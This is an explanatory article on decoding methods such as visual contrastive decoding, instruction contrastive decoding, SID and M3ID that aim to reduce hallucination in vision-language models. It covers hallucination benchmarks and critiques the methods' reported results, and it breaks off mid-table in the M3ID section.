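# Decoding methods that reduce hallucination in vision-language models, and how they fare on medical tasks

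## Why do vision-language models describe things that are not in the image, and what can be changed as they write?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about an X-ray. Sometimes it states things that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Given a picture of a kitchen, it may list a refrigerator where there is only a toaster. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many decoding methods, which aim to reduce hallucination by changing only how the model picks each next word, leaving the trained model as it is. What these methods can achieve depends on how the model produces text.

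### From picture to scores

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a large language model, and a network that connects the two. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and the connecting network converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, so the language model has learned from a great deal of text before it receives any images. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions, and finally tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images.

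The output comes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model then picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and computes a fresh set of scores for the next position.

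*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, by Favero, Zancato and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a kitchen scene in which the model ranks "fridge" above "toaster", though the image contains a toaster and no fridge. Suppose the text so far ends with "an oven and a", and only three tokens can come next. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax.

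| Next token | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| silver | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| toaster | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it writes "fridge". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "fridge" about half the time at the ordinary temperature of 1. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top tokens, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. A higher one spreads probability more evenly, which makes "toaster" and every other unlikely token more likely to be drawn. Top-p sampling, a common variant, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, that set contains only "fridge" and "silver", so "toaster" can't be drawn.

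Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their overall probability. With two beams, it would keep "fridge" and "silver". Suppose the most likely next word is "and" after "fridge", with probability 0.4, and "toaster" after "silver", with probability 0.9. The overall probability is then 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "fridge and" and 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.28 for "silver toaster", so beam search chooses "silver toaster". *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding, explains that greedy search can miss a probable word that follows a less probable one.

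Beam search got the kitchen right only because of the probabilities invented for the example. If the model had favored "fridge" after "silver", beam search would have written "silver fridge". Results on older captioning systems were also mixed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that using five beams reduced invented objects in the models trained in the ordinary way. But in one model trained to maximize a caption-quality score, it raised the share of captions with an invented object from 10.8% to 12.2%.

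A wrong token can also cause later errors, because the model predicts the rest of the text partly from that token. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioner with a copy barred from naming absent objects. After the first invented object, the remaining words differed 47.3% of the time. One invented object sometimes led to another, as when an absent "cat" led the captioner to add an absent "chair".

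### Where the wrong score comes from

Researchers most often attribute hallucination to the language prior, which is what the model would predict next from the text alone. For most tokens this prior is harmless and even necessary. Favero and colleagues plotted the probability of each token in a caption of a chef standing in a kitchen, with and without the image. The two probabilities differed widely for tokens that depend on the image, such as objects and their attributes, but were close for articles and punctuation. They were also close for "kitchen", since the text had already mentioned a chef.

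Vision-language models start to hallucinate when a picture departs from what is usual. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of random noise to a picture of a black banana, and the model's probabilities shifted from "black" toward "yellow" and "green". In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs to LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research. The model produced "seven", and it produced the same token with no picture.

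More recent models also have strong priors. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without supplying any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four such models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, and medical tests were among the easiest to answer without them. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model invents the whole picture rather than a detail in it. The results are still good evidence that a fluent, plausible answer can depend heavily on the text of the question.

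The other commonly suspected cause is how often objects appear, and appear together, in the training data. Li and colleagues tested four models on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object. Between 42% and 55% of the objects the models invented were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In photographs that contained a dining table, 56–66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

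The two causes are hard to separate because captions describe the same kitchens and beaches that the photographs show. They differ in their trigger, though. The word "dwarfs" prompts "seven" even with no image present, whereas the image contributes to the error when a model gives a high score to a chair that isn't there, possibly because it has correctly seen a table. *Residual Decoding* (2026) lists other possible causes from recent work, including a weak link between the image and language parts of the model and training objectives that reward coherent text over accurate text.

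### Counting unsupported statements

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which counts invented objects in captions. A program looks for words that name any of the 80 MSCOCO objects, allowing for synonyms, and checks them against the image's labels and human-written captions. The score comes in two forms, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

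Lower is better for both scores. In one of their examples, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the per-object score is 0.33. The per-caption score is 1 because the only caption counted contains an invented object.

CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can score well by writing little. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's captions grew from an average of 64 words to 91, and the share containing an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP had by far the best scores, 3.7% and 3.4%, but its captions averaged about eight words. Rohrbach and colleagues had seen no clear link with length in 2018, when captions were about nine words long and varied little. If a decoding method lowers CHAIR, evaluators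 therefore need to check whether it also shortened the text.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE partly to avoid this problem. It asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", six for each of 500 photographs, and in half of them the object is present. The absent objects come from three question sets:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects most frequent in the whole collection that are missing from this photograph.
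- **Adversarial:** the missing objects that most often appear together with the ones that are there.

The sets get harder in that order, as expected if frequency and co-occurrence drive the errors. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random set to 81.4% on the popular set and 74.4% on the adversarial set.

Four scores are standard. If TP and FN are the present objects to which the model answers "yes" and "no", and FP and TN are the absent ones to which it does the same, then:

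$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The share of "yes" answers, (TP + FP) / all questions, should be reported alongside accuracy and F1, because a model can get a respectable-looking F1 score without using the image. MultiModal-GPT, one of the 2023 models, answered "yes" to every question in the adversarial set and scored 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7.

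A model can also lean toward "no". In *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the baseline answered "yes" to only 41% of questions, although "yes" was correct for half of them. It wrongly denied about a quarter of the objects that were present and wrongly affirmed 8% of the absent ones. A method that only shifts every answer toward "yes" can raise such a model's accuracy without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones.

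### Failing to see and failing to know

A model that miscounts the dwarfs may have failed to detect them correctly, or it may have detected six and still written the familiar phrase. A model can also detect a white patch on a chest X-ray but lack the medical knowledge to interpret it. The distinction matters because a decoding method adds no information. At best, it helps the model use what it has already extracted from the image or learned in training.

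To find where LLaVA-1.5's errors arise, Ren and colleagues tested its image encoder alone on the POPE questions that the full model had got wrong. They compared the encoder's representation of each image with that of the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder was right in 83% of these cases, and they concluded that hallucinations stem mainly from the language side.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The published precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that the object was in the picture in about 82% of these cases, so an encoder that reported every object as present would have scored almost as well. By the same calculation, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time about absent objects, which LLaVA had invented. Most of the errors in this experiment were denials of a visible object, and the conclusion may hold for those, but the evidence suggests the opposite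 for invented objects.

As further evidence, they compared the model's predictions with and without the image. The average gap between the two, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions), was 1.20 where the model answered correctly and 0.46 where it hallucinated. This fits a dominant language prior, but a model that could not make out the object would also fall back on the text and show the same small gap.

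In the strongest current models, perception appears to be the larger problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. They attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, the error closest to a language prior. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. Reducing it from high to low lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematical tasks and 3 on visual ones, where a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, likewise attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 41% to inferring what is not explicit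 in the picture.

These shares come from tests built to be hard for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, another AI model assigned the causes by looking at the question, the image and the answer, so it would probably have labeled "seven" dwarfs a counting error, whatever produced it.

### Where decoding methods step in

Chen and colleagues group the remedies by when they act. During training, developers can tune the model on data designed to discourage hallucination, or reward it for answers that people judge faithful to the image. This can in principle improve the model's perception and knowledge, but it requires data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Other remedies act after the text is finished. Woodpecker, for example, checks and corrects the text in five stages, many of which depend on additional models, as Ren and colleagues note.

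Decoding methods act in between, while the model is generating text, and don't change its weights. Most of those discussed here change the scores before greedy decoding, sampling or beam search is applied, often by subtracting a second, deliberately weakened prediction. In the kitchen example, a method succeeds if it raises "toaster" or "silver" above "fridge" and leaves the ordinary words around them intact.

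These decoding methods need the model's scores at every step. Favero and colleagues note that their method, M3ID, works without access to the weights, but it still needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, both with the image and without it. Methods that read or alter the model's inner layers also need access to those layers. Users of a model hosted by a company usually get neither the probabilities nor that access. In *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for software written for OpenAI's interface, Anthropic lists the settings that request token probabilities or adjust individual logits as ignored. For newer Claude models, even a temperature below 1 returns an error. OpenAI's support varies by model, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported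 with reasoning models" but got some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

The company that runs a model doesn't face this barrier, but outside researchers do, so they test decoding methods mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, especially LLaVA-1.5. Outside users of a hosted model can only improve their prompts and check the text after it is written.

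## How does comparing an image with a damaged copy change the answer?

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs a vision-language model on an image and on a noisy copy of it, then subtracts part of the second prediction from the first. A word that still scores well when noise obscures the image probably does so because of the language prior, so the subtraction lowers its score. This raises the relative scores of words that depend on the image.

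### A strong model and a weak one

The idea comes from text generation. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large language model alongside a small one from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which is about a hundred times smaller. Their main aim was long text that stays on topic without repeating itself. Small models repeat themselves and drift more than large ones, so a continuation that the small model also rates highly is suspect. They therefore scored each candidate token w by the difference between the two models' log probabilities:

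$$\text{score}(w) = \log p_{\text{large}}(w) - \log p_{\text{small}}(w)$$

In one example, the large model gave a lot of probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text already contained, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The difference between the large and small models' scores strongly favored "1961". On average, human evaluators judged the method's text more coherent 2.6 times as often as they did text from top-p sampling.

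Used alone, the difference can give implausible tokens high scores. In the same example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gave it an even smaller one, so it got the highest score. The difference can also give obvious tokens low scores. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero, and bad continuations scored higher.

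The plausibility constraint deals with both problems. It keeps only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a fraction β of the top token's:

$$p_{\text{large}}(w) \geq \beta \, \max_{u} \, p_{\text{large}}(u)$$

Setting β to 0.1, as the paper does, excludes "NetMessage". After "unic", "orn" is the only token left, so the decoder picks it whatever its score.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues also point out that the same model can be used for both runs if the second run gets less of the preceding text. VCD also runs one model twice, but gives the second run a damaged copy of the image.

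### Two runs for every token

Leng and colleagues proposed VCD in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Run the model on the clean image, the question and the text so far. Run it again with the noised image and the same words.
3. Combine the two sets of logits.
4. Remove every token that fails the plausibility constraint, using the probabilities from the clean image.
5. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities and pick a token, by sampling or any other rule. Add it to the text in both runs and return to step 2.

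The combination in step 3 is

$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{clean}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{noised}}(w) = z_{\text{clean}}(w) + \alpha\,[\,z_{\text{clean}}(w) - z_{\text{noised}}(w)\,]$$

The second form is easier to read because it shows that each word keeps its ordinary score and gets a bonus or penalty proportional to how much the clean image raised or lowered that score. In their survey of decoding, Wang and colleagues use this as the general definition of contrastive decoding, with the noised image as one possible source of the weaker prediction. The contrast strength α is 1 in most of the experiments, and setting it to 0 removes the subtraction.

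The noise builds up over many small steps. Each step shrinks the image v slightly and adds fresh random noise ε:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Leng and colleagues report adding noise with γ = 0.1 at each step, for 999 steps on POPE and 500 on their other tests. Taken literally, this would leave about 7% of the original signal after 50 steps and almost nothing after 500. But the model's predictions kept changing between 500 and 900 steps, so the noise added at each step was probably much smaller. Anyone reproducing the method should check the noise level in the code.

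### A worked example

Suppose the picture shows a black banana, the text so far is "The color of the banana is", and only three words can come next. The numbers are invented, with α set to 1 and β to 0.1.

| Next word | Clean logit | Noised logit | Combined score | Clean probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.54 | yes |
| black | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.44 | yes |
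| purple | −0.5 | −6.0 | 5.0 | 0.02 | no |

Ordinary greedy decoding would output "yellow". Noise barely changes the logit for "yellow", since bananas are usually yellow, but it lowers the logit for "black" by 1.3. The combined score for "black" is 2 × 2.8 − 1.5 = 4.1, compared with 2 × 3.0 − 3.2 = 2.8 for "yellow".

"Purple" has the highest combined score because, like "NetMessage", it was unlikely with the clean image and far less likely with the noised one. The constraint excludes "purple" because its probability with the clean image is below 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054, which leaves "black" with the highest score. Sampling would produce "black" 79% of the time with the constraint and "purple" 66% of the time without it.

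For any two words, the comparison depends on which one loses more when noise covers the image. Chen and colleagues write the difference between a word's clean and noised logits as Δ, and show that the subtraction changes the lead of word A over word B by

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

So A gains on B only if Δ is larger for A. Here Δ is 1.3 for "black" and −0.2 for "yellow", so "black" gains 1.5 logits on "yellow". "Yellow" was 0.2 ahead, so the answer changes to "black".

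Shin (2026), in *BTS*, proves in general that the top word changes only if a rival that passes the constraint gains more on it than the rival's original deficit. The proof uses a contrast branch without any image, but the algebra is the same for a noised one. With β at 0.1, a rival passes only if it is within ln 10, or about 2.3 logits, of the top word. VCD therefore can't choose a correct word to which the model gives less than a tenth of the top word's probability, however strong the contrast.

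### When the subtraction makes a right answer wrong

Leng and colleagues show their black banana among other colorful fruit. Suppose a lemon is next to it. The model correctly answers "black," but the lemon also makes "yellow" somewhat more likely. Adding noise to the image hides the lemon and leaves a dark blur.

| Next word | Clean logit | Noised logit | Combined score | Clean probability | Kept? |
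|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.44 | yes |
| black | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.54 | yes |
| purple | −0.5 | −6.0 | 5.0 | 0.02 | no |

Greedy decoding would have chosen "black". VCD chooses "yellow" because the logit for that word is 1.3 higher with the clean image than with the damaged copy, while the logit for "black" is the same with both. The constraint removes neither word, since both are plausible.

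The formula raises the score of any word that depends on the image, even if the model has misread the image. In the seven dwarfs example, the wording alone prompts the error, so noise doesn't change the score for "seven" and the subtraction lowers it. But if the model mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, noise may hide the coat. The score for "person" then drops in the noised run, and the subtraction makes the error more likely.

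### Does noise bring out the model's expectations?

VCD works only if the noised run favors the same wrong words as the clean run, but more strongly. In the paper's banana example, the logits with the clean image were 16.72 for "black", 14.45 for "dark", 12.30 for "green" and 11.27 for "yellow". With the noised image, "yellow" (14.74) and "green" (13.57) scored higher than "black" (12.57) and "dark" (11.84).

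This is good evidence that noise exposes the language prior, at least for bananas, but it doesn't show a corrected error. The model had already ranked "black" first, and the constraint alone would have removed "yellow" and "green".

Leng and colleagues also counted the objects a model invented in MSCOCO photographs, with and without added noise. With noise, the model invented more of the objects most common in the collection, and more of those that often appear with a dining table, such as cups and bottles. So noise does push the model toward objects that are common or often appear together.

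Noise would also make an object's name more likely when the object is in the photograph. A noised kitchen scene may raise "cup" whether or not there is a cup on the table, and if there is one, the subtraction penalizes a correct word. The method's value depends on whether noise raises "cup" relative to other words more often when the cup is absent, which counts of invented objects don't measure.

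The strength of the effect is also uncertain. Leng and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores fell clearly as they added noise. However, when Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, gave the same model only noised images, its accuracy barely fell, from 88.8% to 88.0% on the random set and from 79.3% to 78.9% on the adversarial one. The two experiments may have used different amounts of noise. If the model gives nearly the same answers for noised and clean images, there are few extra hallucinations to subtract. Noise affected captions more, raising the share that contained an invented object from 49.6% to 56.7%.

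### The results of 2023

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on POPE with three models from that year. The table shows their results on MSCOCO photographs, as percentages, first without VCD and then with it. The last column shows how often the model answered "yes" when asked about an absent object, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Absent objects affirmed |
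|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.29 → 87.73 | 92.13 → 91.42 | 72.80 → 83.28 | 6.2 → 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 78.96 → 80.88 | 83.06 → 79.45 | 72.75 → 83.29 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.26 → 84.26 | 89.97 → 85.84 | 72.61 → 82.05 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.84 → 79.56 | 74.30 → 79.67 | 79.03 → 79.39 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row. But for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the gain came entirely from recognizing more of the objects that were present. Both models also said more often that absent objects were present, which is the error VCD was meant to reduce. For LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial set, these errors rose from about 220 to about 320 in 1,500 questions. Chen and colleagues also found in 2026 that VCD raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.6% and false ones from 8.1% to 10.4%, which left accuracy unchanged.

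Only InstructBLIP affirmed fewer absent objects, and it isn't clear which version of the model improved. The paper's main results are for the version with 7 billion parameters. In the supplement, Leng and colleagues give results for the 13-billion version with VCD that are identical to the smaller model's in every score and margin of error, so one set is almost certainly a copying mistake.

The comparison with the baseline also depends on how the baseline selects words. The baseline and the contrastive method both sampled from the full distribution at the ordinary temperature. Sampling sometimes produces "no" even when the model gives "yes" a higher probability, and greedy decoding avoids this error without using a damaged copy.

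The supplement includes that comparison for LLaVA-1.5 on the random set. Greedy decoding alone reached 87.10% accuracy, almost as high as VCD with sampling. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raised accuracy to 88.49%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 under sampling. Recall rose from 76.29% to 84.56%, but precision fell from 97.33% to 91.78%, which means the model affirmed nearly 8% of absent objects, up from about 2%.

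Part of the reason is in the formula. Suppose that noise made the second run useless, with the same logit c for every word. The combined score would be

$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{clean}}(w) - \alpha c$$

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the multiplication by 1 + α matters. At α = 1, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. VCD can therefore improve accuracy under sampling simply by making the most likely word come up more often. The constraint also has this effect, because it removes unlikely words.

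The paper's tests of its settings suggest that the constraint matters a great deal. On four parts of MME, a test that covers the existence, number, position and color of objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 565 with ordinary sampling. With β, which sets how strict the constraint is, at 0.1, the score stayed between 578 and 592 for every α, the strength of the contrast, from 0.25 to 1. Those differences are well within the margin of error. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lifted the score more, from 592 to 635. Later tests, including those by Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, cast doubt on whether the subtraction contributes at all.

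Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rate free-text answers to 60 questions about 24 images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating rose from 3.23 out of 10 with sampling, again the baseline, to 4.15 with the damaged-copy comparison.

### Misleading the model instead of blurring the image

Other methods keep the subtraction but change how they weaken the second run. M3ID does this in the simplest way, by removing the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image intact and adds a misleading instruction. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the question. This made the second run invent more objects, especially common ones and those that often appear together. Prefixes meant to help, such as telling the model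 that it was an object detector, also increased the number of invented objects, but by less than the misleading ones did.

ICD is designed mainly for models like InstructBLIP, whose connecting network takes the instruction as input while it extracts information from the image. A misleading sentence in the instruction therefore changes what the language model receives about the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the connecting network doesn't receive the instruction, so the sentence can only affect the language model. ICD still helped LLaVA-1.5, but less than it helped InstructBLIP.

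With sampling, ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on the random POPE set from 80.71% to 86.43%, while VCD raised it to 84.53%. The share of MSCOCO photograph captions that included an invented object fell from 20.0% to 15.2% with ICD and to 18.2% with VCD.

The formula printed in the paper is slightly different from VCD's:

$$z_{\text{ICD}}(w) = z_{\text{plain}}(w) - \lambda\, z_{\text{misled}}(w)$$

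The ICD experiments set λ to 1, so a word that passes the filter is scored only by the difference between the two runs. VCD also gives extra weight to the word's ordinary score. Huo and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues both write ICD with VCD's formula, so results reported for ICD may come from different formulas.

A misleading instruction can also make the model refuse to answer, as usually happened when Huo and colleagues asked for free descriptions. The model's scores then reflect the start of a refusal, so they don't help identify objects it might invent.

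### Keeping the parts of the image that matter least

Huo and colleagues argue that noise and misleading instructions are too crude because they don't depend on what the model is about to write. Noise over the whole picture may produce aimless guesses, whereas the useful contrast is a wrong object that fits the scene. Their alternative, self-introspective decoding (SID), weakens the second run partway through the model and leaves the image and question unchanged.

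The language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the current position. SID lets the first three layers process all the image tokens. It then averages the attention that each one receives from the latest position:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} A_j(\text{latest} \rightarrow i)$$

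Here h is the number of attention heads, which compute their weights in parallel, and A_j is the weight from head j. SID keeps the 10% of image tokens with the lowest scores, about 58 of the 576, and drops the rest before the remaining layers. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the tokens it keeps come mostly from the background. The early layers have already processed the whole picture, so the second run still uses rough information about the scene but has little evidence about the cup. SID then subtracts the second run's prediction using VCD's formula and constraint.

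Two checks support the choice of tokens. When Huo and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 with only the 100 lowest-scoring tokens, its accuracy on the random POPE set fell from 88.8% to 55.3%, close to guessing. With the 100 highest-scoring ones, it was still 85.6%. They also varied which tokens the contrast branch kept while holding their number constant, with greedy decoding on the adversarial set:

| Contrast branch | Accuracy (%) |
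|---|---|
| None | 79.3 |
| Least-attended tokens (SID) | 83.3 |
| Random tokens | 80.9 |
| Most-attended tokens | 76.5 |

In the last row, the subtraction does harm. If the model still recognizes the right object in the second run, it gives that object's word a high score, and subtracting that score lowers the score of the correct answer.

VCD reached 80.9% on the same questions, no better than dropping tokens at random. On the random set, where greedy decoding already scored 88.8%, SID scored 89.3% and VCD 87.8%. SID's developers reported these results, but Chen and colleagues also measured a gain with SID, from 83.1% to 84.7%. False "yes" answers also rose in their tests, though only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

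### The cost of the second run

Ordinary decoding runs the model once per token. VCD and ICD run it twice. SID needs one full run plus a reduced one, since the second run repeats only the later layers with a fraction of the image tokens. Huo and colleagues timed the methods with LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial POPE questions, using one NVIDIA V100 processor:

| Decoding method | Weakened in the second run | Runs per token | Time (seconds) |
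|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1 | 494 |
| VCD | Image | 2 | 904 |
| ICD | Instruction | 2 | 974 |
| SID | Image tokens after an early layer | 1 full, 1 reduced | 668 |

VCD took 83% longer than ordinary decoding, ICD 97% and SID 35%. VCD's peak memory use was only about 7% higher. POPE answers are very short, so most of the computation goes into processing the image tokens, which is where SID saves time. Its advantage may be smaller for long captions, where the model spends more of its time producing new words.

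## How does M3ID strengthen the influence of the image as the text grows?

M3ID (multi-modal mutual-information decoding) increases the contrast strength as the text gets longer, whereas VCD applies the same strength to every token. Favero and colleagues designed M3ID this way because they found that an image affects a model's predictions less as a caption gets longer. The contrast branch gets the question and the text so far, but no image.

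### The image matters less as the caption goes on

To measure how much the image matters at a given point, Favero and colleagues compare the model's prediction for the next token with the image (p) and without it (q). Their prompt dependency measure is the distance between the two, usually the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they share no possible tokens. Suppose "black" and "yellow" are equally likely without the image. The distance is 0.32 if the image raises the probability of "black" to 0.9, and 0.07 if the probability rises only to 0.6.

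In LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO photographs, the average distance fell and the number of invented objects rose as the caption grew. A second version of the measure is the rank of the model's top token in the prediction made without the image. After about 30 tokens, the average rank was close to 1, so the model was mostly choosing the words it would have chosen from the text alone.

A small distance between the predictions with and without the image can be harmless. After "Peanut bu", both predictions complete the word "butter", and a caption that has already covered the scene depends less on the image.

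A count of invented objects also depends on how many objects the captions mention at each point. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports rates instead, based on 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions split into 4,989 claims. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose over the course of the caption, from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onward.

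*Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason why the image's influence fades. Attention weights add up to one and the number of image tokens is fixed, so the image's share of attention tends to shrink as the text grows. The effect is modest for a caption. If attention were spread evenly, the share held by LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would fall only from 92% after a 50-token prompt to 79% after another 100 tokens of output.

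The effect can be much larger when a model reasons at length before answering. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), attention to the image became negligible as the reasoning went on, and showing the image again at intervals raised it immediately. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports a similar decline in the reasoning model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, dispute that length itself causes hallucinations. In one test they cropped photographs to about a third of their area, and in another they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer. They argue that the model runs out of objects it recognizes but keeps writing to complete the description.

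The prompt test is ambiguous because the added sentences also put more text between the image and the answer. Cropping adds no text, so it is better evidence that length is not the sole cause. If Zheng and colleagues are right, M3ID addresses only part of the problem, because stopping would be better once the model has nothing left to describe.

### Reversing the fade

Favero and colleagues model the fading as a mixture. They treat the model's log probabilities with the image, l_c, as a blend of an ideal prediction l*, in which the image keeps its full influence, and the prediction without the image, l_u:

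$$l_c = \gamma_t\, l^* + (1-\gamma_t)\, l_u, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here t is the position of the token in the output and λ sets how fast the image's influence fades. At the start γ is close to 1, so the blend is almost entirely the ideal prediction. Solving for l* gives the corrected score:

$$l^* = \frac{l_c - (1-\gamma_t)\, l_u}{\gamma_t} = l_c + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c - l_u)$$

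This is VCD's formula with a missing image instead of a noised one, and with a contrast strength that depends on position:

$$w_t = \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t} = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

Favero and colleagues settled on λ = 0.02 after trying several values on 500 photographs. They also estimated λ directly from the measured decline in the image's influence and got 0.016, so the exponential model is at least roughly right for LLaVA's captions. With λ at 0.02, the strength grows as follows:

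| Position in the output | γ | Contrast strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 6.4 |

The weight passes 1, VCD's usual setting, at the 35th token. The formula has no upper limit, so at the 500th token, which is early in many reasoning traces, the weight would be about 22,000.

M3ID is named after the term l_c − l_u, known as pointwise mutual information. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the image makes a word. The term is 0.69 for a word that is twice as likely with the image and 0 for a word that is equally likely with or without it. Late in a caption, this term dominates the score, so M3ID favors words that the image makes more likely, even if they aren't very likely overall.

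The corrected score can also be written as

$$l^* = l_u + \frac{1}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c - l_u)$$

At the 100th token, M3ID therefore multiplies the image's contribution by 7.4. This restores the ideal prediction if the image's influence has faded by that factor. But the contribution may instead be small because the text has made the next word obvious, or it may be mostly noise, and M3ID amplifies it in those cases too.

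M3ID applies the correction only if the top token's probability with the image is below a confidence threshold of 0.3. After "Peanut bu", for example, the next token has a probability close to 1, so M3ID does not change the prediction. Without this rule, the subtraction would penalize articles, prepositions and word endings, which are easy to predict from the text.

The threshold also protects confident mistakes. In the kitchen example, "fridge" had a probability of 0.51, so M3ID would still write "fridge".

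Now suppose that the model is less sure, and that many other words share the remaining probability. The numbers are again invented.

| Next word | Probability with image | Probability without image | Score at position 10 | Score at position 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.28 | 0.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| toaster | 0.22 | 0.16 | −1.44 | −0.97 |
| samovar | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −5.89 | 1.00 |

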